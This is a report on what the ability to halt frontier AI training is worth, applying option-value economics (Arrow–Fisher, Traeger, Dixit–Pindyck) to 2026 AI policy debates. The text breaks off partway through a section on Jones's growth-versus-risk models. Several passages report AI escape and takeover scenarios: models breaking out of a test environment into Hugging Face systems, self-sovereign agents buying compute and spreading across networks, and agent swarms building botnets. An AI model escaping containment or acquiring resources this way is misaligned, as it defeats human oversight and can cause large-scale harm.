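# What the Ability to Halt Advanced AI Development Is Worth

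## What an option to halt is

An option to halt is a working ability to stop the training of more capable frontier AI models at some later date, with no obligation to use it. Frontier models are the most advanced models under development at a given time. Few companies build them. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) counted four labs at the top of the field. Training such a model takes compute, which means chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity that runs them. A thousand chips running for a hundred days supply about as much compute as ten thousand chips running for ten. A halt in this sense applies only to training stronger models, so people could keep using the chatbots and coding agents they already have.

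Economists have long studied decisions that cannot be undone and where waiting brings more information, such as whether to dam a valley or build a factory. Their methods put a value on keeping the choice open. The same methods can help assess what the ability to halt AI development is worth to people who do not yet know whether they will need it.

### Halting now and being able to halt later

In public debates about slowing AI, people tend to conflate three questions: whether developers should halt now, whether anyone should be able to halt them later, and how much that ability is worth. Someone can oppose a halt today and still want it to be possible later.

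Many people inside the industry hold that combination of views. In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies (1,386 by a later count) signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" and that the world lacks the tools to slow progress across the whole frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools, but did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said they did not want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, signed without knowing whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, but he thought it negligent to have no plan for one (remarks collected in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls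 For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*).

People who want the ability to halt AI development disagree sharply about using it. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiating an international slowdown. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, signed the July statement, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

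Neither position settles what the ability is worth. Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher who signed the statement, called having the option "obviously good". This is right in the textbook case, because the holder of an option never has to use it. But somebody has to pay for the ability to halt AI development, it may fail when tried, and whoever holds it may use it badly. Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, also signed the statement but warned that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

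### The parts of an option

Suppose a railway sells a seat for $100 with no refund, or for $120 with a full refund up to the evening before departure. The extra $20 buys a right, which the traveller exercises by cancelling. Buying the refundable ticket doesn't mean the traveller plans to stay at home. If the chance of having to cancel is *p*, the refundable ticket costs 120 × (1 − *p*) dollars on average, which equals $100 when *p* is one in six. A traveller who thinks the chance is higher should pay the extra $20. If the railway honoured only half of all refund claims, the chance of cancelling would have to be one in three for the traveller to break even on the extra $20.

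| Part | Refundable ticket | Option to halt |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Cancel and recover the fare | Stop the training of more capable frontier models |
| Holder | The traveller | A company, a government or a group of states |
| Price | $20 | The cost of building and keeping up monitoring, legal powers and agreements |
| Exercise | Cancelling | Carrying out the halt |
| Cost of exercise | The missed trip | Delayed benefits, and ground lost to anyone who keeps training |
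| Last date | The evening before departure | The point after which a halt would no longer prevent the harm |

Unlike the traveller, who has a contract with a seller, the holders of an option to halt have to build it themselves.

**Who could hold it.** A company already holds the option over its own training runs. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company wrote in the disclosure, which Nolan quotes, that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the internal prototype involved. It also paused parts of its frontier development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). This was a partial use of the option, and OpenAI still released a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in early September. A company that holds the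 option alone judges for itself when to use it. OpenAI has pledged to pause development if a model reaches the "critical" tier of its own safety policy. Nolan reported that several outside experts believed the breach might have crossed that line and that OpenAI had not confirmed whether it did.

Companies could also hold the option jointly. *Coordinated Pausing*, an older proposal, would have developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses certain research, the other developers learn of the result and pause related work, and all of them resume only after adequate precautions are in place.

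Governments have wider reach. In mid-2026, US measures led Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and required OpenAI to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. Both measures concerned access to models that companies had already trained. A halt also has to cover training runs inside companies, before any release, and deal with developers abroad. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that even purely domestic limits would slow Chinese companies somewhat, since they would have weaker American models to copy or steal from.

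Only a group of states could stop frontier training everywhere. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours a long global halt, proposes that countries build a shared "off switch". MIRI argues in the *Summary* of its paper on AI governance that they could start on it without first agreeing that a halt is necessary. Ball thinks the United States and China would be enough to begin with.

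A halt is stricter than the "pacing" that many AI executives now support. Lifland and colleagues define pacing as controlling when developers in one or many countries build AIs that pass a set level of capability. Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman has likewise said that progress would stay rapid. But the two measures need much of the same machinery, because enforcing either one requires knowing who is training what and being able to hold them back.

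The option to halt AI development expires at a time nobody knows in advance. It can expire because the harm has already happened, or because a halt can no longer be enforced. MIRI considers monitoring advanced chips a promising way to enforce a halt because few suppliers make them, but expects it to become much less promising if the supply chain expands first. Better algorithms would also make enforcement harder, since a developer who needs far less compute is far harder to find.

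### Steps that nobody can take back

An option to halt would be worth little if people could undo every mistake, because they could go ahead, see what happened and then reverse course. An irreversible step is one whose effects nobody can later undo without giving up too much. AI development involves several kinds of irreversible step, which differ in how suddenly they happen and how much they limit later choices.

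Loss of control is the gravest risk. MIRI uses the term for AI that pursues goals out of line with human interests, and expects human extinction as the likely result. Ball has sketched a version in which "self-sovereign" agents earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks. Such agents would have no owner who could stop them, and a halt in training would come too late to affect them. The Hugging Face breach was far less serious than this, since Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself. Amodei fears similar behaviour from more capable AI. He worried in September that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Unlike extinction, damage of that size would in principle be repairable, though at great expense.

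The release of model weights is quicker and more limited. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model responds. After a developer publishes them, anyone can keep a copy, and the developer cannot recall it. Geo News' *Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?* (2026) points out that open models are harder to control because users can also alter the weights, possibly for malicious purposes. Theft of the weights has much the same effect. But the loss covers one model at roughly one level of capability, and a later halt could still prevent the training of stronger ones.

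An economy comes to depend on deployed AI systems gradually, without anyone deciding on it as a whole. A bank that hands its back office to AI agents can hire people again, but doing so costs more as the old staff leave and take their skills with them. Since a halt leaves existing models running, this dependence is a smaller obstacle to stopping training than to switching off deployed systems. Customers and investors could still oppose a halt if they have planned on better models each year.

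Halting can also be hard to reverse. One OpenAI employee who signed the July statement under the name viemccoy promised to fight "to ensure we don't pause forever", fearing a bureaucracy of "endless unachievable gates". The fear has some basis, since MIRI describes a short pause as time to prepare a stable, long-term moratorium. Some losses would remain even if a halt ended on schedule. A country that stopped alone might not regain its lead. Patients who died waiting for a treatment could not be brought back, a point Amodei makes through his own father, who died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A fair estimate of the option's value has to count these losses along with the ones a halt would prevent.

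### Discounting, net present value and hazard

Discounting makes costs today comparable with harms years away by converting future amounts into their value today. An amount *X* that arrives in *t* years is worth *X* / (1 + *r*)^*t* now, where *r* is the yearly discount rate. At 5 percent, $100 in ten years is worth about $61 today.

Net present value (NPV) is expected benefits minus expected costs, with later amounts discounted in this way. Suppose a monitoring system costs $50 million now and has a 70 percent chance of preventing a $100 million loss in ten years. At a 5 percent discount rate, the expected benefit is worth 0.7 × $61 million, or about $43 million, so the NPV is minus $7 million and the system appears not to be worth its cost. At a 2 percent rate, the same benefit is worth about $57 million and the NPV is plus $7 million. Only the rate differs between the two calculations,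 and the choice of rate matters more the further off the harm is.

Hazard is the chance that a catastrophe happens in a given month if it has not happened already. With a constant monthly hazard *h*, the chance of catastrophe within *n* months is 1 − (1 − *h*)^*n*. A hazard of 1 percent a month gives about an 11 percent chance over one year and about 45 percent over five. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. A 10 percent chance over a decade corresponds to a constant hazard of about 0.09 percent a month. Treating the hazard as constant is a simplification, since it could well rise as models grow more capable.

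By the same formula, a halt that removes a 1 percent monthly hazard for six months lowers the chance of catastrophe in that year from 11 to about 6 percent. If the hazard then returns to its old level, the halt has only postponed the danger by six months. It lowers the risk permanently only if people use the time to make later development safer. Amodei says he rejected the pause proposed in 2023 because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He thinks an extra year or two would be well worth having now, because there is so much to study in current models.

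### The calls for a slowdown in September 2026

Amodei published that argument on 12 September 2026. Within nine hours Elon Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, had publicly endorsed it or its direction. Amodei gave two reasons for the change of pace. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, known as recursive self-improvement, and the Hugging Face breach had shown what large numbers of misaligned agents would do. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies and democratic governments agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that those governments then seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

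OpenAI had made a slightly stronger statement a few days earlier. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, promised to advocate international approaches to "determining when and how development should slow or stop" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown*).

The first obstacle was competition. Each lab feared losing ground if it slowed down alone, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) had described in July. Some companies also rejected coordination outright. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said that each lab had the responsibility and the incentive to train safely by itself, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia saw no need for new laws. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) also listed profit motives among the obstacles and noted that Anthropic and OpenAI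 had been racing towards potentially record-breaking share offerings, although OpenAI had put off its own for the year.

The Trump administration was no more ready to act. President Trump dismissed the warnings as "negative forces", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already ruled out a pause, saying China would not join one. Amodei partly agreed about China. He wrote that democracies could slow down only as much as their lead allowed, and that some useful forms of coordination between companies were legally difficult without government support. Others doubted the motives behind the calls. David Sacks, a former Trump adviser, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily, and said that if they refused, it would show they were seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that entrench the companies already in front.

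At the White House on 29 September, Trump and the heads of major AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary and creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord At The White House?*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In late November Amodei called for binding legislation and announced steps Anthropic would take itself, including delaying its next training run. By early December members of Congress had put forward three bills, one still a discussion draft, that would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

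## The value of learning before an irreversible step

A government with the power to block a training run can wait for evidence before deciding whether to allow it. An ordinary net present value calculation leaves out the gain from waiting, because it compares going ahead today with never going ahead. Environmental economists noticed this omission half a century ago, when they studied plans to build on wild land.

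### The mistake in ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, began by criticizing studies of pollution damage for treating "a stochastic or probabilistic phenomenon as being deterministic". Analysts replaced each uncertain quantity with a single expected figure and then calculated as though they knew it. Arrow and Fisher showed that this method undervalues preservation when a development can't be undone and the planner will know more later, because building now gives up the chance to use that knowledge. They called the value of that chance, which the calculation omits, quasi-option value.

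Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied plans to run a ring road around Paris through public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their expected values make irreversible decisions too often, which he called the irreversibility effect. The effect holds even for risk-neutral planners, who care only about the average result, so the argument for waiting doesn't depend on being cautious.

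The effect can be large even when development looks like a much better bet. In *Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1989) considered a perennial wild relative of corn found in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. A commercial crop bred from it would make corn cheaper to grow, but developing the land would wipe the plant out. They assumed a 25 percent chance that preserving the land would bring any such benefit and a 90 percent chance that developing it would pay. The expected future benefits were $3.1 billion for development and under $0.8 billion for preservation, yet the option value was still $328 million. Development was worth starting only if its immediate benefits exceeded those of preservation by more than that amount, whereas a planner who ignored the research would have gone ahead for any margin at all. The figures are partly invented, so they illustrate the method and do not value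 the site.

Irreversibility does not by itself rule out a project. Arrow and Fisher wrote that it lowers the project's benefits, which planners should still weigh against the costs as they would for any other project. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) quotes this passage in reply to critics and describes quasi-option value as a shadow tax on development. The tax, which nobody actually pays, is the amount that a planner who has ignored future learning should subtract from the estimated value of building today.

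### A choice over two periods

Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, set out the argument in a small model with three steps:

1. In the first period a planner either preserves a valley or develops it, without knowing how well the development would turn out.
2. Before the second period begins, the planner learns the true state of the world, written θ.
3. A planner who preserved the valley now chooses again. A planner who developed it has nothing left to choose.

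The planner finds the right first move by working backwards, picking the best second-period choice for each possible state before averaging over the states. The error in the ordinary method is that it averages first and chooses afterwards.

The value of preserving the valley today depends on what the planner can do tomorrow. Traeger distinguishes three cases and compares each with developing today. In the formulas below, *u*₁ is welfare in the first period and *u*₂ is welfare in the second, already discounted to today. A 1 stands for development, a 0 for preservation and E for the average over the possible states.

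| Value | What the planner does | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| *L*, with learning | Waits, learns θ, then picks the better choice | *u*₁(0) + E[max{*u*₂(0,0,θ), *u*₂(0,1,θ)}] |
| *P*, with postponement only | Waits, then chooses on today's information | *u*₁(0) + max{E[*u*₂(0,0,θ)], E[*u*₂(0,1,θ)]} |
| *N*, now or never | Gives up the project for good | *u*₁(0) + E[*u*₂(0,0,θ)] |
| *D*, develop today | Develops and cannot go back | *u*₁(1) + E[*u*₂(1,1,θ)] |

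*L* is never smaller than *P*, because a planner who learns something can always ignore it. This is a case of Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of the larger of two numbers is at least as big as the larger of their averages. *P* is never smaller than *N*, because a planner with the option to develop AI later does not have to use it.

Four measures follow from these values:

- Net present value is *D* − *N*, the gain from developing today over never developing.
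- Quasi-option value is *L* − *P*, the gain from learning for a planner who has waited.
- Simple option value is *P* − *N*, the gain from being able to develop later, with no new information.
- Dixit–Pindyck option value is max{*D*, *L*} − max{*D*, *N*}, the gain from choosing "now or later" with learning over choosing "now or never".

The last of these comes from Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's book *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). They compared a firm that can delay an investment to the owner of a call option, who may buy a share at a fixed price but doesn't have to.

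Developing today is the right choice only if *D* is greater than *L*. Subtracting *N* from both sides turns this into Traeger's decision rule: act now only if

NPV > quasi-option value + simple option value.

Simple option value is easy to overlook. A planner who declines to build today bears only the cost of the delay, not the loss of the project's whole net present value, because the project will still be available next period.

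### Traeger's examples

Suppose a project costs 1 and pays either 2 or 0 with equal chance, and welfare without it is zero. A discount factor β converts next period's amounts into today's value. At a discount rate of 5 percent per period, β is 1/1.05, or about 0.95.

Developing today is worth −1 + ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 0, the same as never developing, so NPV is zero and the ordinary method favours neither. Waiting without learning only delays the same gamble by one period, so simple option value is also zero. With learning, the planner develops in the good state, for a gain of β × (2 − 1), and does nothing in the bad one, so waiting is worth β/2 on average. All of this is quasi-option value, and it makes waiting the better choice. The Dixit–Pindyck value is also β/2.

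If the good payoff is 4 instead, developing today is worth −1 + ½ × 4 = 1, so NPV is 1 and the project looks attractive. A planner who waited and then built without new information would get the same value one period later, so simple option value is β. A planner who learned first would build only in the good state and get ½ × β × 3, or 3β/2. Quasi-option value is the difference, β/2. The planner should wait if 3β/2 > 1, or equivalently if β > 2/3.

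That condition is easy to meet when the wait is short, since β falls to 2/3 only if the discount rate is 50 percent per period. At 5 percent a year, β stays above 2/3 as long as the answer arrives within about eight years.

Doubling the good payoff raised simple option value but left quasi-option value at β/2. In both versions, information helps the planner only by preventing a loss of 1 in the bad state, which occurs half the time.

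Traeger also tries a good payoff of 1.5, which makes NPV −¼. Without new information, a planner would never build and so would have no loss to avoid. But a planner who learns that the state is good can build and earn a net 0.5, so quasi-option value is β/4.

| Good payoff | β | NPV | Simple option value | Quasi-option value | Dixit–Pindyck value | Better choice today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
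| 2 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0.475 | 0.475 | Wait |
| 1.5 | 0.95 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | Wait |
| 4 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.475 | 0.425 | Wait |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | Develop |

With a payoff of 4 and β at 0.95, a planner who compared NPV with quasi-option value alone would wrongly build today. With β at 0.6, building today is right even though quasi-option value is still positive. The economist A. Myrick Freeman argued in 1984 that quasi-option value could be negative. Fisher and Hanemann replied in 1985 that he had confused it with the net benefit of preservation, *L* − *D*. In the table's last row, quasi-option value is 0.3 and *L* − *D* is −0.1.

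They did agree with Freeman that quasi-option value is a result of a properly structured analysis, not an input to it. Comparing *L* with *D* already counts it, so adding it as a separate benefit of preservation would count it twice.

### What kind of value it is

Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, made quasi-option value precise by relating it to the value of information, a standard idea in decision theory. Quasi-option value is what information is worth to a planner who has preserved the valley, since after development the planner has no choice left for that information to improve. Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004), in *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?*, restate Hanemann's point by subtracting the value of information after development, which is zero, from its value after preservation. If a developer could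 tear everything down at no cost, information would still have value after development, and much of the reason for waiting would disappear.

The value of information in the decision as a whole can be lower than the quasi-option value. It measures how much better off a planner is with learning than without, given the best first move in each case. When the good payoff is 4 and β is 0.95, a planner who expects to learn nothing builds today and gets 1, while one who expects to learn waits and gets 1.425. The information is worth 0.425, slightly less than the quasi-option value of 0.475. When β is 0.6, both planners build today and the information is worth nothing, although the quasi-option value is 0.3. A government deciding how much to spend on research should therefore use the value of information, since quasi-option value is calculated on the assumption that the government will wait.

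These results assume that the planner must develop either fully or not at all. Hanemann found that some of them need modifying when the planner can choose how much to develop.

### Why the two traditions get different numbers

For some years it seemed that quasi-option value and the Dixit–Pindyck value might be the same. In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997, published in a journal in 2000), Fisher argued that they were formally equivalent. He reasoned that postponing a decision is useful only if one will learn in the meantime, and that learning is useful only if one can still postpone. Equivalence would have let environmental economists borrow from the much larger literature on investment and financial options.

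Mensink and Requate (2005), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, found flaws in Fisher's proof. Fisher had subtracted one maximum from another as if the planner would preserve in both cases, but a planner who expects no new information may well build today. Mensink and Requate split the Dixit–Pindyck value into quasi-option value and a pure postponement value. The postponement value, *P* − *D*, is the gain from acting later instead of now when nothing is learned in between. It is often negative.

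Dixit and Pindyck's own example shows the difference. A factory costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year. A widget sells for $200 this year, and from next year the price will be either $300 or $100 for ever, with equal chance. The interest rate is 10 percent. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) works out both values:

- Building now has an NPV of $600.
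- Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth about $773, so the Dixit–Pindyck value is $173.
- Waiting a year and building whatever the price is worth about $545, so quasi-option value is about $227.

The two option values differ by about $55, the amount the firm loses by starting a year late. The Dixit–Pindyck value subtracts this loss, and quasi-option value leaves it out.

According to Aslaksen and Synnestvedt, each side was right about the case it had in mind. Fisher was thinking of a planner who would preserve the land even without new information, Mensink and Requate of a firm that would invest at once. Traeger's model covers both cases, and his general relation between the measures can be written as

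Dixit–Pindyck value = max{0, quasi-option value + simple option value − max{NPV, 0}}.

The two values are therefore equal when simple option value is zero and NPV is either zero, as in his first example, or negative. They usually differ when a project is worth doing today but might be worth delaying. According to the 2015 paper, Fisher conceded in a 2005 reply that the equivalence holds only in special cases.

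Traeger recommends the Dixit–Pindyck value for making a decision because it is simpler to use. If it is positive, the decision-maker should wait. If it is zero, they should build the project if its NPV is positive and drop it if its NPV is negative. For explaining a decision, he prefers to use quasi-option value, which isolates the gain from learning, and simple option value, which shows how much of the project's value remains after a delay.

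The 2015 paper is more critical and argues that quasi-option value has little practical use. If this year's widget sold for $10 more, the Dixit–Pindyck value would fall by $10 but quasi-option value would not change, so a firm that looked only at quasi-option value would not notice that waiting had become more expensive. This is a good reason not to use quasi-option value as a decision rule, but a weaker objection to using it to measure how much the expected research contributes.

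The paper also argues that Hanemann was wrong to say that quasi-option value is never below the value of information. His claim is correct under his own definition of the value of information, in which the uninformed planner can still act later. The criticism fails because it equates that value with the Dixit–Pindyck value, which is measured against a "now or never" choice.

### Training a stronger model as the irreversible step

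The same arithmetic applies to training a more capable AI model. Suppose a government can let a training run start now or make it wait a year. Training costs 1. If the model turns out to be controllable, it brings benefits of 4. If not, it does irreversible harm that cancels out the benefits. The two outcomes are equally likely, and a year of tests on existing models would show which one to expect.

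With β at 0.95, training now is worth 1 and waiting is worth 1.425, so the government should wait even though training now has a positive NPV. The year's research accounts for 0.475 of the value of waiting. If the tests revealed nothing, waiting would be worth only 0.95, which is 0.05 less than training now. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, makes the general point that delay gains nothing if further information cannot resolve the ignorance. Amodei objected to the 2023 pause that models were still too weak to learn much from, which amounts to saying that quasi-option value was low at the time. The example assumes that tests on existing models are enough, but some dangers may show up only in the stronger model.

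Many AI researchers fear outcomes much worse than losing the benefits. Suppose a bad outcome causes a harm of 10 on top of the cost of training. Training now is then worth −1 + ½ × 4 − ½ × 10, or −4. Waiting is still worth 1.425, because a government that learns of the danger will not let the run start, however large the harm would have been. The advantage of waiting therefore rises from 0.425 to 5.425.

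Neither option value is that high. Quasi-option value and the Dixit–Pindyck value are both 1.425, because both compare waiting with the best choice an uninformed government could make, which is to refuse to allow the training at all. That comparison assumes the government has the power to refuse. A government that cannot stop the run gets −4, so a power to delay the run that always worked and cost nothing would be worth the full 5.425.

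## Calculating a price for the ability to stop

In the last example, the power to delay a training run always worked, and the tests that guided it were never wrong. In practice, warnings may be missing or false, and a halt may fail. A simple price calculation can account for both problems. The one below is this report's own illustration. Its figures are invented, but they show which facts matter most.

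### A formula for the price

Suppose a new generation of AI has probability *p* of being dangerous. Developing it brings a loss *L* if it is dangerous and a benefit *B* if it is safe. A warning comes before the irreversible step with probability *d* if the AI is dangerous and *f* if it is safe. The holder of the option attempts a halt after any warning, and the halt works with probability *q*, the stopping probability. A successful halt is final and prevents both the benefit and the loss, so its outcome is worth zero. All amounts are present values.

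The ability to stop saves *L* when development is dangerous, the warning comes and the halt works. It costs *B* when a false warning leads to a successful halt of something safe. On average it is therefore worth

*q*[*p·d·L* − (1 − *p*)·*f·B*].

Let *p* be 0.1, *B* 10, *L* 100, *d* 0.5 and *f* 0.1. With no way to stop, development is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100, or −1. The bracket comes to 5 − 0.9, so the ability to stop adds 4.1*q*. Development is worth starting only if 4.1*q* is greater than 1, so *q* must exceed about 0.24.

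Most warnings in this example are false. True warnings occur in 5 percent of cases and false ones in 9 percent, so the chance of danger after a warning is only about 36 percent. Halting is still right, because it avoids an expected loss of about 36 and gives up an expected benefit of about 6.

If *p* were only 1 percent, the bracket would be negative and the holder should ignore the warning. With the other figures unchanged, a warning is worth acting on only when *p* is above about 2 percent. A law that forced a halt after every warning could therefore do more harm than good.

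### Who could have refused to start

If development will happen anyway, the ability to stop is worth 2.05 at *q* = 0.5, because it raises the value of the outcome from −1 to 1.05. A government that could refuse to start would do so if it had no way to stop later, and would get zero, so the ability to stop is worth only 1.05 to it. The Dixit–Pindyck value also applies to a decision-maker who can refuse to start.

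The two figures diverge further as the danger grows:

| Chance of danger, *p* | Development with no way to stop | Ability to stop at *q* = 0.5, if development happens anyway | Ability to stop at *q* = 0.5, if one could refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 4.5 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 10% | −1 | 2.05 | 1.05 |
| 20% | −12 | 4.6 | 0 |
| 50% | −45 | 12.25 | 0 |

For a government that can refuse development, this option has value only when *p* is between about 2 and 11 percent. Below that range, its warnings are not worth acting on, and above it, the government would not start development even with the option. For a government that cannot prevent development, perhaps because the developers are abroad, the option becomes more valuable as the danger increases.

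### The value of upkeep

Suppose the stopping probability falls by 20 percent a year, for example because chips spread to places inspectors cannot reach. After three years it is 0.5 × 0.8³, or 0.256. The ability to stop is then worth about 1.05 if development will happen anyway, and about 0.05 if one could refuse it.

Keeping *q* at 0.5 for those three years is therefore worth about 1.00 to either kind of holder, or a tenth of the whole benefit of safe development. Without discounting, that is the most either should pay for upkeep over the period. Of that total, 0.41 comes from preventing the first year's decline, 0.33 from the second's and 0.26 from the third's. Upkeep that only halved the rate of decline, to 10 percent a year, would leave *q* at about 0.36 and be worth 0.44.

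Shortly after the third year, *q* drops below 0.24, and a government that can refuse development no longer gains anything from the option to halt it. Repairs are then worth nothing to that government until they bring *q* back above 0.24. Raising *q* from 0.1 to 0.2, for example, would be worth nothing to it, but would be worth 0.41 to a government that cannot refuse development. A government that can refuse therefore has reason to maintain a working option but may see no reason to start rebuilding a weak one.

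### Better and worse warnings

The quality of the warnings matters as much as the power to act on them. The next table uses the same values of *p*, *B* and *L* as before.

| *d* | *f* | Value of the bracket | *q* needed for starting to pay | Value at *q* = 0.5, if development happens anyway | Value at *q* = 0.5, if one could refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 4.1 | 0.24 | 2.05 | 1.05 |
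| 0.9 | 0.1 | 8.1 | 0.12 | 4.05 | 3.05 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 5.0 | 0.20 | 2.50 | 1.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 0.43 | 1.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | None is enough | 0.25 | 0 |

Raising *d* by 0.1 adds 1.0 to the bracket, and lowering *f* by 0.1 adds 0.9. The two are nearly equal, even though the loss is ten times the benefit, because development is nine times as likely to be safe as dangerous.

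In the last row, a warning is as likely when development is safe as when it is dangerous, so it carries no information. A government that could refuse development gains nothing from the option to halt. If development will start anyway, the option is still worth 0.25, because development has a negative expected value and even a random halt sometimes ends it.

### How an ability to stop can encourage starting

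*Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment* (Abel, Dixit and colleagues, 1996) found that the option to disinvest later generally raises a firm's incentive to invest now. Similarly, a traveller who would never have booked a non-refundable seat may book a refundable one.

In the example, a government that had no way to stop development but could refuse to start it would refuse, and the risk of catastrophe from this development would be zero. At *q* = 0.5, the government starts, and the chance of catastrophe is *p*(1 − *d·q*), or 7.5 percent. The risk is highest, at about 8.8 percent, when the option to halt is only just good enough to justify starting, and it falls to 5 percent if halts always work.

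Starting is worthwhile on the government's own figures, because the expected benefits are 8.55, after allowing for false halts, and the expected losses are 7.5. The danger is that those figures are wrong. If *q* is actually 0.2, starting is worth −0.18 and carries a 9 percent risk of catastrophe. If the loss is actually 200, starting is worth −6.45 even with *q* at 0.5. In both cases the government would have done better without the ability to stop, because it would not have started.

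*AI Safety* (2024) extends a similar worry with the example of a rock climber who is certain to fall. Chalk improves her grip, so she climbs higher and falls further. Similarly, a safety measure that only postpones an AI system's first failure until the system is more powerful makes the failure worse. This reasoning assumes that failure is certain. In the numerical example, however, nine projects in ten are safe, and a working halt is like letting the climber come down. The analogy fits better when people trust a halt that would not work.

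The side effect also depends on who decides. A company that bears only a small part of the loss may start development whether or not anyone can stop it later. The ability to stop then lowers the risk from 10 to 7.5 percent without changing the company's decision to start. The encouragement to start matters most for people who would otherwise hold back, such as a regulator deciding whether to permit a training run.

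A regulator could limit the effect by demanding proof that a halt works before granting permission, or by capping the remaining risk. A cap of 6 percent would require *q* to be at least 0.8. No value of *q* could meet a cap of 4 percent without better detection, because half of the dangers arrive without warning.

### How much risk faster growth is worth

In the formula, the size of *L* relative to *B* depends on how much people gain from becoming richer and how much they lose if everyone dies. The Stanford economist Charles Jones studied this comparison in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023, published in a journal in 2024), which examines how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for AI-driven growth.

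In his first model, AI raises consumption by 10 percent for every year people run it, but each year brings a chance δ that everybody dies. A social planner, an imagined decision-maker who acts for everyone, chooses how long to run it. The planner should continue until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals the growth rate divided by δ. In the United States that value is about 6 today, since a year of life is worth around $250,000 and consumption per person is around $40,000.

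With δ at 1 percent the planner should run AI until the value of a year of life reaches 10. How long that takes depends on risk aversion, written γ, which describes how quickly extra consumption loses its worth:

- When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare, and the value of a year of life rises only with the logarithm of consumption. It reaches 10 when people are 55 times richer, after 40 years, and the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction on the way.
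- When γ is 2, the value of a year of life rises in a straight line with consumption. It reaches 10 when people are 57 percent richer, after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4 percent.

If δ is 2 percent, the target is 5, which is below today's value of 6, so the planner should not run AI at all. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up", and when γ is 1, switching from the lower figure to the higher reduces the time the planner should run AI from 40 years to zero.

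Risk aversion matters so much because welfare has a ceiling when γ is above 1. On a scale where death is 0 and a year of life today is worth 6, the ceiling at γ = 2 is 7. Unlimited wealth would add only 1 to today's 6, while extinction would take away all 6. When γ is 1 there is no ceiling, so enough wealth can outweigh almost any danger.

The first model has no growth once AI is off. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, added ordinary growth of 2 percent a year. This mattered most with γ close to 1, where the best running time fell from 37 years to 15, because people who will get richer anyway have less reason to accept the risk from AI.

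### From acceptable risk to a price

Jones's second model fits the formula more closely. In it, deploying AI brings a single, immediate risk of extinction, and if people survive, growth is 10 percent a year instead of 2 percent. Jones calculated the highest risk worth accepting, both for this AI and for one that also halves the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

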